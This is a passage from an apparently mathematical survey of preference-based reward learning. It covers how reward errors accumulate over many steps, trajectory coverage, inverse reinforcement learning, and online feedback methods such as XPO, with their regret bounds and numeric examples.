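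To separate the error due to finite data from the error due to misspecification, a researcher could fix the reward model's size and $N$, keep adding comparisons, and measure how much $\hat r$ overestimates the reward of the returned responses. The first error would shrink towards zero if the comparisons covered those responses, while the second would remain. Gao and colleagues varied the data only up to 90,000 comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues fitted their formula to the height of the peak, not to the decline after it.

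Experiments with a gold reward model cannot measure the effect of biased human labels, because the gold score is used both to label the data and to judge the results. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. The mathematics tests avoid this problem by checking answers directly, but their reward model may have learned to reward something other than correctness. If it rewards confident explanations, for instance, more comparisons of the same kind would make it learn that preference more accurately, and with a large $N$ it would still select confident wrong answers.

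## Reward error over many steps

Unlike a language model that answers one prompt, a robot acts many times, and each action changes the state in which it acts next. Theorists model this as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon* $H$. The *occupancy* $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode, so the occupancies add up to $H$.

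Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the value of a policy is its reward summed over its occupancy. If the developer knows the dynamics $P$, the occupancy of a given policy does not depend on the reward estimate, and

$$V_{\hat r}(\pi)-V_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big].$$

The three-term decomposition of regret still holds, with each error summed over the $H$ steps of the episode. If $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r$ on every state and action, the plug-in policy's regret can be up to $2H\varepsilon$, compared with $2\varepsilon$ for a single step.

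### An error collected on every visit

Suppose an agent chooses between a task that earns 3 in total and a waiting state that it then occupies for 50 steps. Waiting earns nothing, but $\hat r$ assigns it 0.1 per step. Over 50 steps the error adds up to 5, so the plug-in policy waits and its regret is 3. Over 20 steps the error would add up to only 2, and the policy would do the task. The error changes the policy's choice only when the wait is longer than 30 steps, because the total error then exceeds the 3 earned by the task.

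The total is so large because the agent meets the same error on every visit. If a fixed policy passed through 50 different states whose errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors would partly cancel, and their total would have a standard deviation of only 0.7. Optimisation undoes much of this cancellation, as it does across prompts. If each of the 50 states has two equally good actions with independent errors of that size, the plug-in policy overstates its total reward by 2.8 on average.

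### Comparing whole trajectories

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Zhu and colleagues assume that people compare two trajectories by their total rewards, with Bradley-Terry noise. For a linear reward, each comparison then contributes the difference between the two summed feature vectors:

$$u_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[\phi(s_{ih},a_{ih})-\phi(s'_{ih},a'_{ih})\big],\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^\top.$$

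Their error bound for the MLE has the same form as in the one-step case, with this trajectory covariance replacing $\Sigma$.

Trajectory comparisons are good for finding errors that build up. When a rater compares 50 steps of waiting with the completed task, the true rewards differ by 3 and the rater prefers the task 95% of the time, so a few answers are enough. Comparing one step of waiting with one step of another worthless activity is far less efficient. An error of 0.06 per step would reverse the choice between waiting and completing the task, and reducing the standard error to half of that takes about 4,400 comparisons.

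However, the constant $\gamma$, the smallest value of $p(1-p)$, now depends on the horizon $H$. If rewards can differ by $R$ at each step, totals can differ by $HR$, and $\gamma$ is close to $e^{-HR}$. For $R=1$, going from one step to ten multiplies the number of comparisons that the bound requires by about 19 million. This is a worst case, and the factor does not grow with the horizon if the total reward stays within a fixed range regardless of episode length.

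If the dynamics are known, the developer can compute each policy's occupancy, average the features over it, and apply pessimistic maximum likelihood as before. The regret bound again requires good data coverage only of the comparator policy.

People can also compare two actions in the same state by their long-run consequences. Zhu and colleagues model these comparisons with $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The MLE then estimates $Q^*$ directly, and its greedy policy performs well if the data cover every feature. They found it hard to add pessimism when coverage is poor, because a pessimistic method needs a low plausible value for each candidate policy and these comparisons bound only the value of acting optimally.

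### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

Coverage is more demanding when feedback judges only a trajectory's total reward. Suppose the data take each of two actions half the time at every step, and the comparator always takes the first. The first action is twice as likely under the comparator as in the data, so the per-step concentrability coefficient is 2. Over $H$ steps, the comparator's trajectory appears in the data with probability $2^{-H}$, so the trajectory coefficient is $2^H$, which is about a million for $H=20$. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any per-step coefficient $C$ there is a problem whose trajectory coefficient is $C^H$.

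Bounding the smaller, per-step coefficient would be enough for a guarantee if the developer observed a reward at every step, but it isn't enough with trajectory comparisons. Zhan and colleagues prove that even when this coefficient is bounded and the true reward is a sum over steps, for every method there is a problem on which no amount of data eliminates its regret.

Suppose a task has two steps, and every trajectory in the data takes action L once and action R once, in either order, so that each action appears half the time at each step. R is either worth 1 more than L at both steps or worth 1 less at both. In both cases, all the trajectories in the data have the same total reward, so every comparison between them is a coin flip and it is impossible to tell from the data whether to take L twice or R twice. Any method therefore has a regret of at least 1 in one of the two cases. A few comparisons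 of L with R at a single step would be enough to tell which action is better.

If each step's action in the data had been chosen independently, trajectory comparisons would have separated the steps' contributions to the reward. Zhan and colleagues use a coefficient $C_r$ that compares reward errors instead of probabilities, much like the $C$ in the bound for RPO. With 20 independent choices and an unknown reward gap between the two actions at each step, $C_r^2$ is only 10, while the trajectory coefficient is about a million. The larger coefficient is relevant when a developer assumes nothing about the reward, so that each sequence of actions could have an unrelated total.

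Their algorithm keeps every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum and picks the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. For rewards from a family with covering number $\mathcal N$, its regret against a comparator is at most of order

$$\frac{C_r}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

When the upper bound is stated in terms of the trajectory coefficient $C_{\text{tr}}$, a lower bound of order $\sqrt{(C_{\text{tr}}-1)/n}$ nearly matches it for large $n$. If the developer measures rewards relative to the policy that produced one side of the comparisons, the learned policy is also at least as good as that policy with high probability. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the worst-case optimum is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the set with a penalty in practice.

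### When the dynamics are estimated too

If the developer also has to learn how actions change the state, a second error enters. Let $\hat P$ be the estimated dynamics and $\hat V(s')$ the value that the two estimates together assign to continuing from $s'$. For a fixed policy, the total error is

$$\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)\hat V(s')\Big],$$

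where the occupancy is the one under the true dynamics. (If $\hat V$ depends on the number of steps left, the sum also runs over steps.) A mistake about where an action leads therefore has the same effect as a mistake about its reward, and the policy again collects it on every visit.

Zhan and colleagues extend their method by taking the worst case over plausible dynamics as well. Their regret bound gains a second term, of order

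$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{\log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ bounds the total reward of a trajectory, $\mathcal N_P$ measures the size of the family of dynamics and $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the comparator's states and actions. Per-step coverage is enough for this term, because the data show every transition separately. Nobody has to judge the trajectories used to learn dynamics, so they can be much cheaper than comparisons. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the number of these unlabelled trajectories grows as $H^2$, and objects that the nested optimisation is nearly intractable. It proposes a more practical method that needs more unlabelled data.

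A language model writing a single answer avoids this second term. The state is the text so far, and each new word is appended to it, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. But in a conversation, the next state depends on a person whose goals and beliefs the model cannot observe.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study such hidden states in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. The learner uses a model of the dynamics to maintain a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and computes the features for the Bradley-Terry fit from these beliefs. The error in the reward parameter has three parts: sampling error from the comparisons, error from the wrong dynamics model, and bias from regularisation. More comparisons reduce the sampling error but cannot correct the dynamics model.

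A wrong model also adds a new error to the belief at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci keep the accumulated error bounded by assuming that

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1.$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. If $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$, the condition requires $\kappa_P$ to exceed 0.6, and many environments are too predictable to meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so beliefs may remain accurate without it.

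### KL-penalised policies with unknown transitions

A KL penalty can speed up learning over many steps too. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the sharpest known result, for a learner that knows the rewards exactly but not the transitions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is $1-1/H$ per step, which makes $H$ an effective horizon. A simulator supplies $N$ sampled transitions for each of $K$ state-action pairs, and the plug-in method computes the best penalised policy for the observed transition frequencies.

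Up to logarithmic factors, and once $N$ exceeds roughly $H$, its regularised regret is at most of order

$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{H^3}{N}},\;\frac{H^3}{\beta N}\right).$$

The two rates meet at $N=H^3/\beta^2$, where the regret is about $\beta$. For $H=50$, that is 125,000 transitions per pair at $\beta=1$ and 12.5 million at $\beta=0.1$. Liu also proves that any algorithm needs a total of at least order $KH^3/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ transitions to guarantee a regret of $\varepsilon$, even if it chooses where to sample. This lower bound holds when $\varepsilon$ is below roughly the smaller of $H$ and $H^2/\beta$. The bound needs some such limit on $\varepsilon$ because the reference policy, which requires no data, has a regret of at most $H^3/(8\beta)$.

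The factor $H^3$ comes from loops. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent stays there with probability $1-1/H$ each time. With $H=50$ and $N=1{,}000$, the estimated probability of staying has a standard error of 0.0044. But a small change in this probability greatly changes the expected number of visits, so the loop's value, about 25, has a standard error of 2.8. In Liu's simulations of the fast regime, with $H$ from 20 to 320, the regret multiplied by $\beta N$ grew as $H^{3.02}$. When Liu replaced each loop with a chain of separate states, the exponent dropped to about 2.

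These are not bounds on the harm from a wrong reward, since $N$ counts transitions and the reward contains no error. Some of the theory does apply to estimated rewards. For any policy, however the developer trained it,

$$\text{regularised regret}(\pi)=\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\big(1-\tfrac1H\big)^t\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This extends the one-step identity by summing the divergence over the states that $\pi$ itself visits. Liu also treats the transition error as a reward error, so the argument that regret becomes quadratic once the errors in long-run value fall below $\beta$ should carry over.

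The exponent of $H$ may differ, though. If the dynamics are known and the developer averages $N$ independent ratings of the looping state's reward, each with noise variance 1, the error is about $1/\sqrt N$ per visit and about $H/\sqrt N$ in the loop's value. For a single choice between such loops, the fast rate is then of order $H^2/(\beta N)$. If nobody rated the loop, or the reward family cannot represent its reward, neither rate applies.

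### Rewards inferred from a person's choices

Sometimes the only data are records of what people did. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a model from econometrics in which a person in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q$ is the long-run value that the person expects, possibly with future rewards discounted. Their method recovers the reward in two stages:

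1. Estimate $Q$ at each step by maximum likelihood from the observed choices.
2. Subtract the estimated value of the next state from $Q$, using regression to average over the states that followed.

A pessimistic planner then uses the estimated reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $A$ available actions, the mean squared error in the estimated $Q$ is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2e^{2H}A^2\log(H\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}.$$

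At $H=10$, the exponential factor alone is 485 million. The bound for the choice probabilities has no such factor, because the factor appears only when the method converts probabilities into values. Long-run values can differ by as much as $H$, so a person may choose a bad action with a probability near $e^{-H}$. A tiny error in that probability is a large error in its logarithm. When two actions differ in value by 10, a person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. After 1,000 choices, the developer has probably never seen the worse action chosen and can't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

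If a person considers only the current step, $Q$ is the reward, and the exponential factor would not grow with $H$. As with comparisons, errors in large gaps rarely change which action looks better, but they matter if the developer reuses the reward in an environment where the same action has different consequences.

Choices reveal only differences in $Q$ between actions in the same state. To fix the level of $Q$, Li and colleagues assume that one action has a long-run value of zero in every state. This assumption cannot be confirmed from the choices.

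### A set of rewards instead of one

An expert who always acts optimally reveals even less, because their choices do not show how much worse the other actions are. Many rewards then explain the same behaviour. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the whole *feasible set*, which contains every reward between −1 and 1 that makes the expert's policy optimal. A reward belongs to it exactly when it has the form

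$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}P_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the expert never takes }a\text{ in }s\},$$

where $V_h$ is any function of the state that is zero after the last step, and $A_h$ is any non-negative function. The terms in $V$ cancel on average from one step to the next, so they cannot change which policy is best under these dynamics. The term in $A$ is an unknown penalty for each action that the expert avoids.

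Metelli and colleagues measure accuracy by the *Hausdorff distance*. Two sets are within $\varepsilon$ of each other if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\varepsilon$ on every state, action and step. They assume that the developer can query both the expert and the environment in any state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, reaching distance $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ then takes

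$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

queries, up to constants and logarithms. No method can do better in the worst case, and sampling every state and action equally often achieves it. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 52 million.

Their analysis improves on a 2021 paper by Metelli and others, which showed that for each feasible reward, the estimated problem has a feasible reward nearby, at a distance limited by the errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy. That nearby reward could fall outside the permitted range, but the 2023 construction keeps it between −1 and 1.

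Developers often narrow the set of feasible rewards by requiring the reward to depend only on the state. Metelli and colleagues show that this can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the expert chooses between two actions. The preferred action leads to state X with probability just over one half and otherwise to state Y, while the other leads to each with equal probability. A feasible reward must be at least as high for X as for Y. But if the estimated probability is just under one half, the estimated set contains only rewards that are at least as high for Y as for X. If the true reward is 1 for X and −1 for Y, every reward in the estimated set differs from it by at least 1, however small the error in the probability. The same instability can occur if the reward must stay the same at every step, or if the expert's action must be better than the others by a fixed margin.

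If an estimated reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one everywhere, optimising it in any other environment with the same states and actions loses at most $2H\varepsilon$. The result of Metelli and colleagues guarantees that the estimated set contains such a reward, but does not identify which one it is.

Choosing the wrong reward from those that explain the demonstrations can produce a bad policy when the environment changes. Suppose an expert presses button 1, which leads to room X, instead of button 2, which leads to room Y. The true reward is 1 for being in X, but a reward of 1 for pressing button 1 explains the behaviour equally well, and the two rewards differ only by terms in $V$. If someone swaps the wiring, button 2 leads to X, but a policy trained on the second reward still presses button 1 and has a regret of 1. More demonstrations with the original wiring cannot distinguish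 the two rewards.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for a single reward that minimises the total regret of experts acting under different dynamics. It proves a finite-sample guarantee for finding a reward under which all the experts are approximately optimal, provided the developer can already optimise a known reward. How well that reward transfers depends on how much the experts' environments differ.

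*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to infer a reward that works across a class of dynamics, including those in which nobody observed the expert. The developer chooses the dynamics in which to observe the expert, within a fixed budget of demonstrations. The paper assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's policy is optimal for an entropy-regularised objective, so the expert sometimes takes worse actions, and how often it takes them shows how much worse they are.

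## Collecting new feedback with the policy being trained

Most of the bounds so far assume that the developer collects all the comparisons before training starts. If annotators are still available, the developer can also ask them about responses from the trained policy. Each round of this loop has four steps:

1. Fit $\hat r$ to all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Compute a new policy, usually the best penalised policy for $\hat r$.
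3. Draw a prompt and two responses, at least one of them from the new policy.
4. Ask an annotator which response is better, add the answer to the data and return to step 1.

Theorists usually assume one comparison per round. Developers often collect a large batch before each refit.

The loop is good at finding overrated responses. In the flattery example with $\beta=0.05$, the reference policy flatters once in 10,000 tries, while the penalised policy flatters 69% of the time because $\hat r$ gives flattery 1 instead of its true reward of 0, and gives the other answers 0.5. If annotators compare 20 of the penalised policy's answers with answers from the reference policy, about 14 of the comparisons involve flattery. It would take about 70,000 comparisons between two reference answers to include that many. The estimate predicts that flattery wins 62% of these comparisons, but it wins only 38%,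 so a few dozen comparisons are enough to reveal the error.

Underrated responses are harder to correct. In the case with A, B and C, suppose every new comparison is between the plug-in policy's choice and the existing system's answer, C. The policy starts with B, whose fitted reward falls from 1.39 towards its true value of 0.5 as comparisons accumulate. A's fitted reward stays at 0.41, so the policy switches to A only if B's win rate drops below 60% at some point. There is about a 23% chance that this never happens, in which case the policy loses 0.5 in every round. If A had won only two of its first five comparisons, its fitted reward would be −0.41 and the policy would never try it, because C's score is fixed at 0. A wins two or fewer of five comparisons in about 12% of samples.

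### Cumulative regret

To evaluate the whole process, theorists add up the regret of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ used in $T$ rounds:

$$\text{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_t)\big].$$

This is the *cumulative regret*. The regularised version subtracts the KL penalty from both values and uses $\pi^*_\beta$ as the comparator. A policy stuck on B has a cumulative regret of $0.5T$, which grows linearly. If cumulative regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the average regret per round falls like $1/\sqrt T$. After 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 100 and $\log T$ is 9.2.

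Cumulative regret is a natural measure for a system that serves users while it learns, but a developer who shows the intermediate policies only to paid annotators cares about the final policy. A bound on cumulative regret still helps, because a policy picked at random from the $T$ rounds has an expected regret of $\text{Reg}(T)/T$.

### Optimism

The standard remedy for untried responses is *optimism*, which scores each policy by a high plausible value of its reward. Let $\overline V_t(\pi)$ be an upper estimate that, with high probability, is at least the true value of every policy. If $\pi_t$ maximises it, then

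$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_t)\;\le\;\overline V_t(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_t)\;\le\;\overline V_t(\pi_t)-V_r(\pi_t).$$

The regret in a round is therefore at most the uncertainty about the policy the developer is about to sample. If that uncertainty is large, the regret may be large too, but the new comparison should reduce the uncertainty.

With fixed data, the developer needs to be pessimistic instead, because an optimistic developer would choose a response whose reward is poorly estimated and never collect the comparison that could reveal the mistake.

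In the A, B and C case, adding two standard errors gives A a score of 2.2 and B a score of 3.6, so the policy starts with B. After about six more comparisons at B's true win rate, B's score drops below A's and the policy tries A. If A had won only two of its first five comparisons, its score would be 1.4, and the policy would return to A after about 24 comparisons of B.

### Exploratory preference optimisation

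For a language model, computing an upper estimate for every policy is impractical. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, obtain optimism by adding one term to the DPO loss. Their method (XPO) repeats three steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$, a response from the current policy and a response $\tilde y_t$ from the reference policy.
2. Ask an annotator to compare them and add the result to the data.
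3. Compute the next policy by solving
$$\min_\pi\Big\{L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)\Big\},$$
where $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is summed over all comparisons so far.

The second term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. It is RPO's imitation term with the opposite sign, and it plays the same role as the minus sign in the online version of VPO. The term is optimistic because it favours reward functions that give high rewards to untried responses. If two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well and agree on the reference policy's usual responses, but one also gives a high reward to a response nobody has tried, the best penalised policy for that reward function puts more probability on the untried response and less on the usual ones.

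Without the bonus term, the loop finds new responses only by chance, and Xie and colleagues prove that this can take exponentially long in $1/\beta$. For any $\beta$ below 0.087, they construct a problem with two possible responses, where the reference policy almost never produces the better one, so the loop doesn't sample it. If online DPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy, then with constant probability its regularised regret is at least 1/8 in each of the first $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

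**The guarantee.** Suppose the policy family contains $\pi^*_\beta$, total rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\beta|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ is at most $V_{\max}$ for every candidate policy and response. For a suitable $\alpha$, the best of the policies that XPO produces has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a regularised regret of at most order

$$(V_{\max}+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}},$$

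where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The developer can pick out the best one with validation data.

The *coverability coefficient* $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the all-policy concentrability coefficient under the best possible data distribution. For a single prompt, it equals

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sum_y\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y).$$

With two responses, the coefficient is at most 2, even if the reference policy almost never produces one of them. The bound therefore has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the developer can let $\beta$ shrink as $T$ grows to obtain a bound on plain regret. But if the family includes, for each of a billion answers, a policy that always gives that answer, the coefficient is at least a billion.

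The proof starts from an exact identity. The regularised regret of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[\beta\log\pi-\beta\log\pi^*_\beta\big]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[e_\pi(y)-e_\pi(\tilde y)\big],\qquad e_\pi=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-r.$$

The optimistic term in the loss keeps the first part small. The second part is the error in the reward gap between a response from the policy and one from the reference policy. Annotators compare pairs of this kind in each round, so a large error is likely to appear in the data. $C_{\text{cov}}$ limits how many times a new policy can introduce errors that the earlier comparisons missed.

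Like the bounds for fixed data, this bound is too loose to use for choosing a sample size. With $R=V_{\max}=1$, $C_{\text{cov}}=2$ and $\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)=20$, the bound is still 1.3 after a million rounds, even without its unknown constant. The optimisation problem is also generally non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as $\beta$ falls. In their preliminary experiment on language models, XPO matched DPO variants that use passive or heuristic exploration, while using significantly fewer comparisons.

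### Comparisons that leave the important gap unknown

Optimism works only if the new comparison reduces the uncertainty that led to the choice. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that earlier methods can fail to reduce it, for reasons that depend on where the two responses come from.

The online version of VPO samples both responses from the current policy. Li and Yan consider an example with one response worth 1, two worth 0, and a uniform reference policy. VPO measures rewards relative to a calibration policy, which in this example usually gives the good response. With probability 4/9, neither response in the first round is the good one. The feedback then contains no information about how the bad responses compare with the good one, so the optimistic estimate gives at least one bad response the highest allowed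 reward, $r_{\max}$, and gives the good response 0. The next policy produces the good response with probability below $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, so the next round will probably not include it either.

With probability at least 16%, the regularised regret stays above 1/2 until round $\frac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. With $r_{\max}=1$, that is about 11,000 rounds at $\beta=0.1$ and about 243 million at $\beta=0.05$. As with pessimism, the choice of reference point causes the problem. Here, measuring rewards relative to a good response makes every other response look promising.

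XPO compares each response from the policy being trained with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a worthless response, and gives each of two better ones, with rewards $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$, with probability $1/\kappa$. Nearly every comparison is then against the worthless response, and both of the better ones win almost every time, so the data do not show which of the two is better. The policy divides its probability equally between them. When $\beta$ is small, its average reward in each round is therefore about 1 lower than if it always gave the best response.

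Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, a regularised regret of at least 0.01 persists until round $\min\{\kappa,\frac12e^{r_{\max}}\}$. For $r_{\max}=10$ and $\kappa=10{,}000$, that is 10,000 rounds. This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which contains the factor $e^{2R}$. The example requires a wide range of rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no comparison has a nearly certain outcome, and the lower bound covers only about one round.

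**One response from each of the last two policies.** Li and Yan's own method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It also measures optimistic rewards relative to the current policy instead of a fixed one. As the policy improves, so do the responses it is compared with, so the results remain informative. For $A$ separate responses and no prompts, the cumulative regularised regret is at most of order

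$$\big(\tau+\kappa^\beta\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big)\times\text{a polynomial in }A,\;r_{\max}\text{ and }\log T.$$

$\kappa$ and $\tau$ limit how badly the reference policy can conflict with people's preferences. If people's reward-based odds favour one response over another by a factor of at least $\tau$, the reference policy makes the worse one at most $\kappa$ times as likely as the better one. With $\kappa=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\kappa^\beta$ is only about 2.5.

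The drawback is a slower rate in $T$, with an exponent of 0.52 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.67 at $\beta=1$, compared with 0.5 for XPO. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding exponential constants requires some slowdown. Their bound also grows at least as fast as $A^2$, which makes it uninformative for the huge number of answers a language model can write.

### Exploring with one policy and improving another

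*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) combines exploration and pessimism. In each round, the method finds an exploring policy whose average features differ from the previous policy's in the direction the data cover worst, much as in active learning for a fixed pool of questions. Annotators compare a response from the exploring policy with one from the previous policy. The method then builds a confidence set of rewards and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case improvement over the previous one, where the worst case is taken over that set.

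By the argument for pessimism, the regret of the chosen policy is at most a multiple of the uncertainty about the gap between the best policy and the previous one. The gap from the previous policy is most uncertain for the exploring policy, so reducing that uncertainty also reduces the bound on regret.

For linear rewards with $d$ weights, Jia proves that the cumulative plain regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T/\gamma$, up to logarithms, where $\gamma$ is again the smallest possible value of $p(1-p)$. No algorithm can guarantee less than order $d\sqrt T$. If the reward is a sum over $H$ words, with separate $d$ weights for each position, the upper bound becomes $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T/\gamma$ and the lower bound $dH\sqrt T$. The method is therefore optimal in $d$ and $T$, up to logarithms, but the upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $1/\gamma$ in the first case and $\sqrt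 H/\gamma$ in the second.

This bound has a factor of $d$, while the bound for fixed data has only $\sqrt d$ because it also contains a coverage coefficient, which can reach $\sqrt d$ even when the comparisons are spread as well as possible. With 4,096 features and rewards that differ by at most 1, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 takes about 43 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

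The regret in these bounds covers only the pessimistic policies and leaves out the exploring policy, whose responses may be much worse. Leaving it out is reasonable if only annotators see those responses, but not if the developer collects feedback from ordinary users. Jia also reports better results than existing preference-optimisation methods on five benchmark datasets.

### When greedy updates are enough

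Wu and colleagues show that under a KL penalty the loop can work without optimism. Their algorithm fits the MLE in each round and uses the best penalised policy for it, with no bonus. One response comes from that policy and the other from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the family of $N$ candidate rewards contains the true one, the cumulative regularised regret is at most of order

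$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The *eluder dimension* $d_E$ measures how often a new comparison can still be uncertain given the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is about $d\log T$.

The result depends on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy's probabilities within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's in either direction. The upper limit gave the guarantee for fixed data. When the policy collects new feedback, the lower limit also prevents any response's probability from falling to zero, however low its estimated reward. With three responses equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta=1$, each keeps a probability of at least 12%, so the policy keeps trying A after an unlucky start. At $\beta=0.1$, the minimum is about one in 66,000.

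The errors therefore shrink under every policy that the method could choose. The squared reward error after $t$ rounds is of order $1/t$, and under a KL penalty the regret in each round is proportional to the squared error, so the total regret over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$. Kang proves that the cumulative regret of the top-ranked response stays bounded, but under the same restrictive margin assumption as his result for fixed data.

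The exponential failures and the logarithmic bound apply to different stages of the same loop. Suppose one answer has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good answer once in 10,000 tries. At $\beta=0.05$, the best penalised policy gives it almost every time. If the initial estimate rates all answers equally, the current policy is the reference policy, and with two draws per round the good answer first appears after about 5,000 rounds on average. Each of those rounds has a regularised regret of 0.54, for a total of about 2,700. The slow logarithmic growth can begin only after that, and the bound includes this initial regret in its constant.

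The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ allows for such delays. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT worked best with $\beta$ between about 0.01 and 0.02, where the factor is at least $5\times10^{21}$. This is a worst case, but it means the theorem gives no useful guarantee at those settings.

An optimistic policy finds the good answer sooner when the answers share features, because one comparison can then rule out many of them. If each of 10,000 answers has its own unknown reward, the policy may have to try most of them.

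Wu and colleagues compared the greedy and optimistic methods in simulations with six responses, five features and $\beta=1$. Cumulative regret grew at a similar rate for both, and was slightly higher for the greedy method. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is only 2.7 at $\beta=1$, so the simulations don't test the small values of $\beta$ at which greedy updates are most likely to fail. A test on language models would need to compare one-shot training, a greedy loop and an optimistic loop, using the same number of comparisons and a small $\beta$.

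### Other penalties

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with a general *f-divergence*, the average of $f(w)$ under the reference policy, where $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(w)=w\log w$ gives the KL divergence. Their optimistic algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and compares responses from the last two policies. Its cumulative regularised regret is at most of order

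$$\frac{C_f}{\beta}\,d_E\log(NT/\delta),\qquad C_f=\max\frac{1}{w\,f''(w)},$$

with the maximum taken over responses and plausible rewards. The constant measures how strongly an error in the reward can change a response's probability, relative to that probability.

For KL, $C_f=1$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the bound contains a factor of 10, whereas the bound for greedy updates contains 22,000. Adding a chi-squared term, $f(w)=w\log w+(w-1)^2$, makes the ratio $1/(1+2w)$, so $C_f$ is below 1. This may barely improve the bound, however, because the ratio is largest for the response with the smallest $w$, where it is close to 1. With the KL divergence in the other direction, $f(w)=-\log w$, the ratio is $w$, and $C_f$ is at least 1.

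The theorem does not cover the chi-squared penalty on its own, which can give a low-scoring response zero probability. A loop that samples only from the trained policies might never generate that response again.

A second algorithm avoids computing a bonus by sampling the responses whose probabilities would change most if the estimated reward changed. Its regret after $T$ rounds is of order $d/T$, but the proof covers only the limit of large $T$. In simulations with ten responses and 25 features, this method did better than optimism, and greedy sampling was competitive with both. Wu, Shi and colleagues suggest that the greedy policy explores because it is random, but they do not prove a bound for it under general penalties.

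### A reward family that stays wrong

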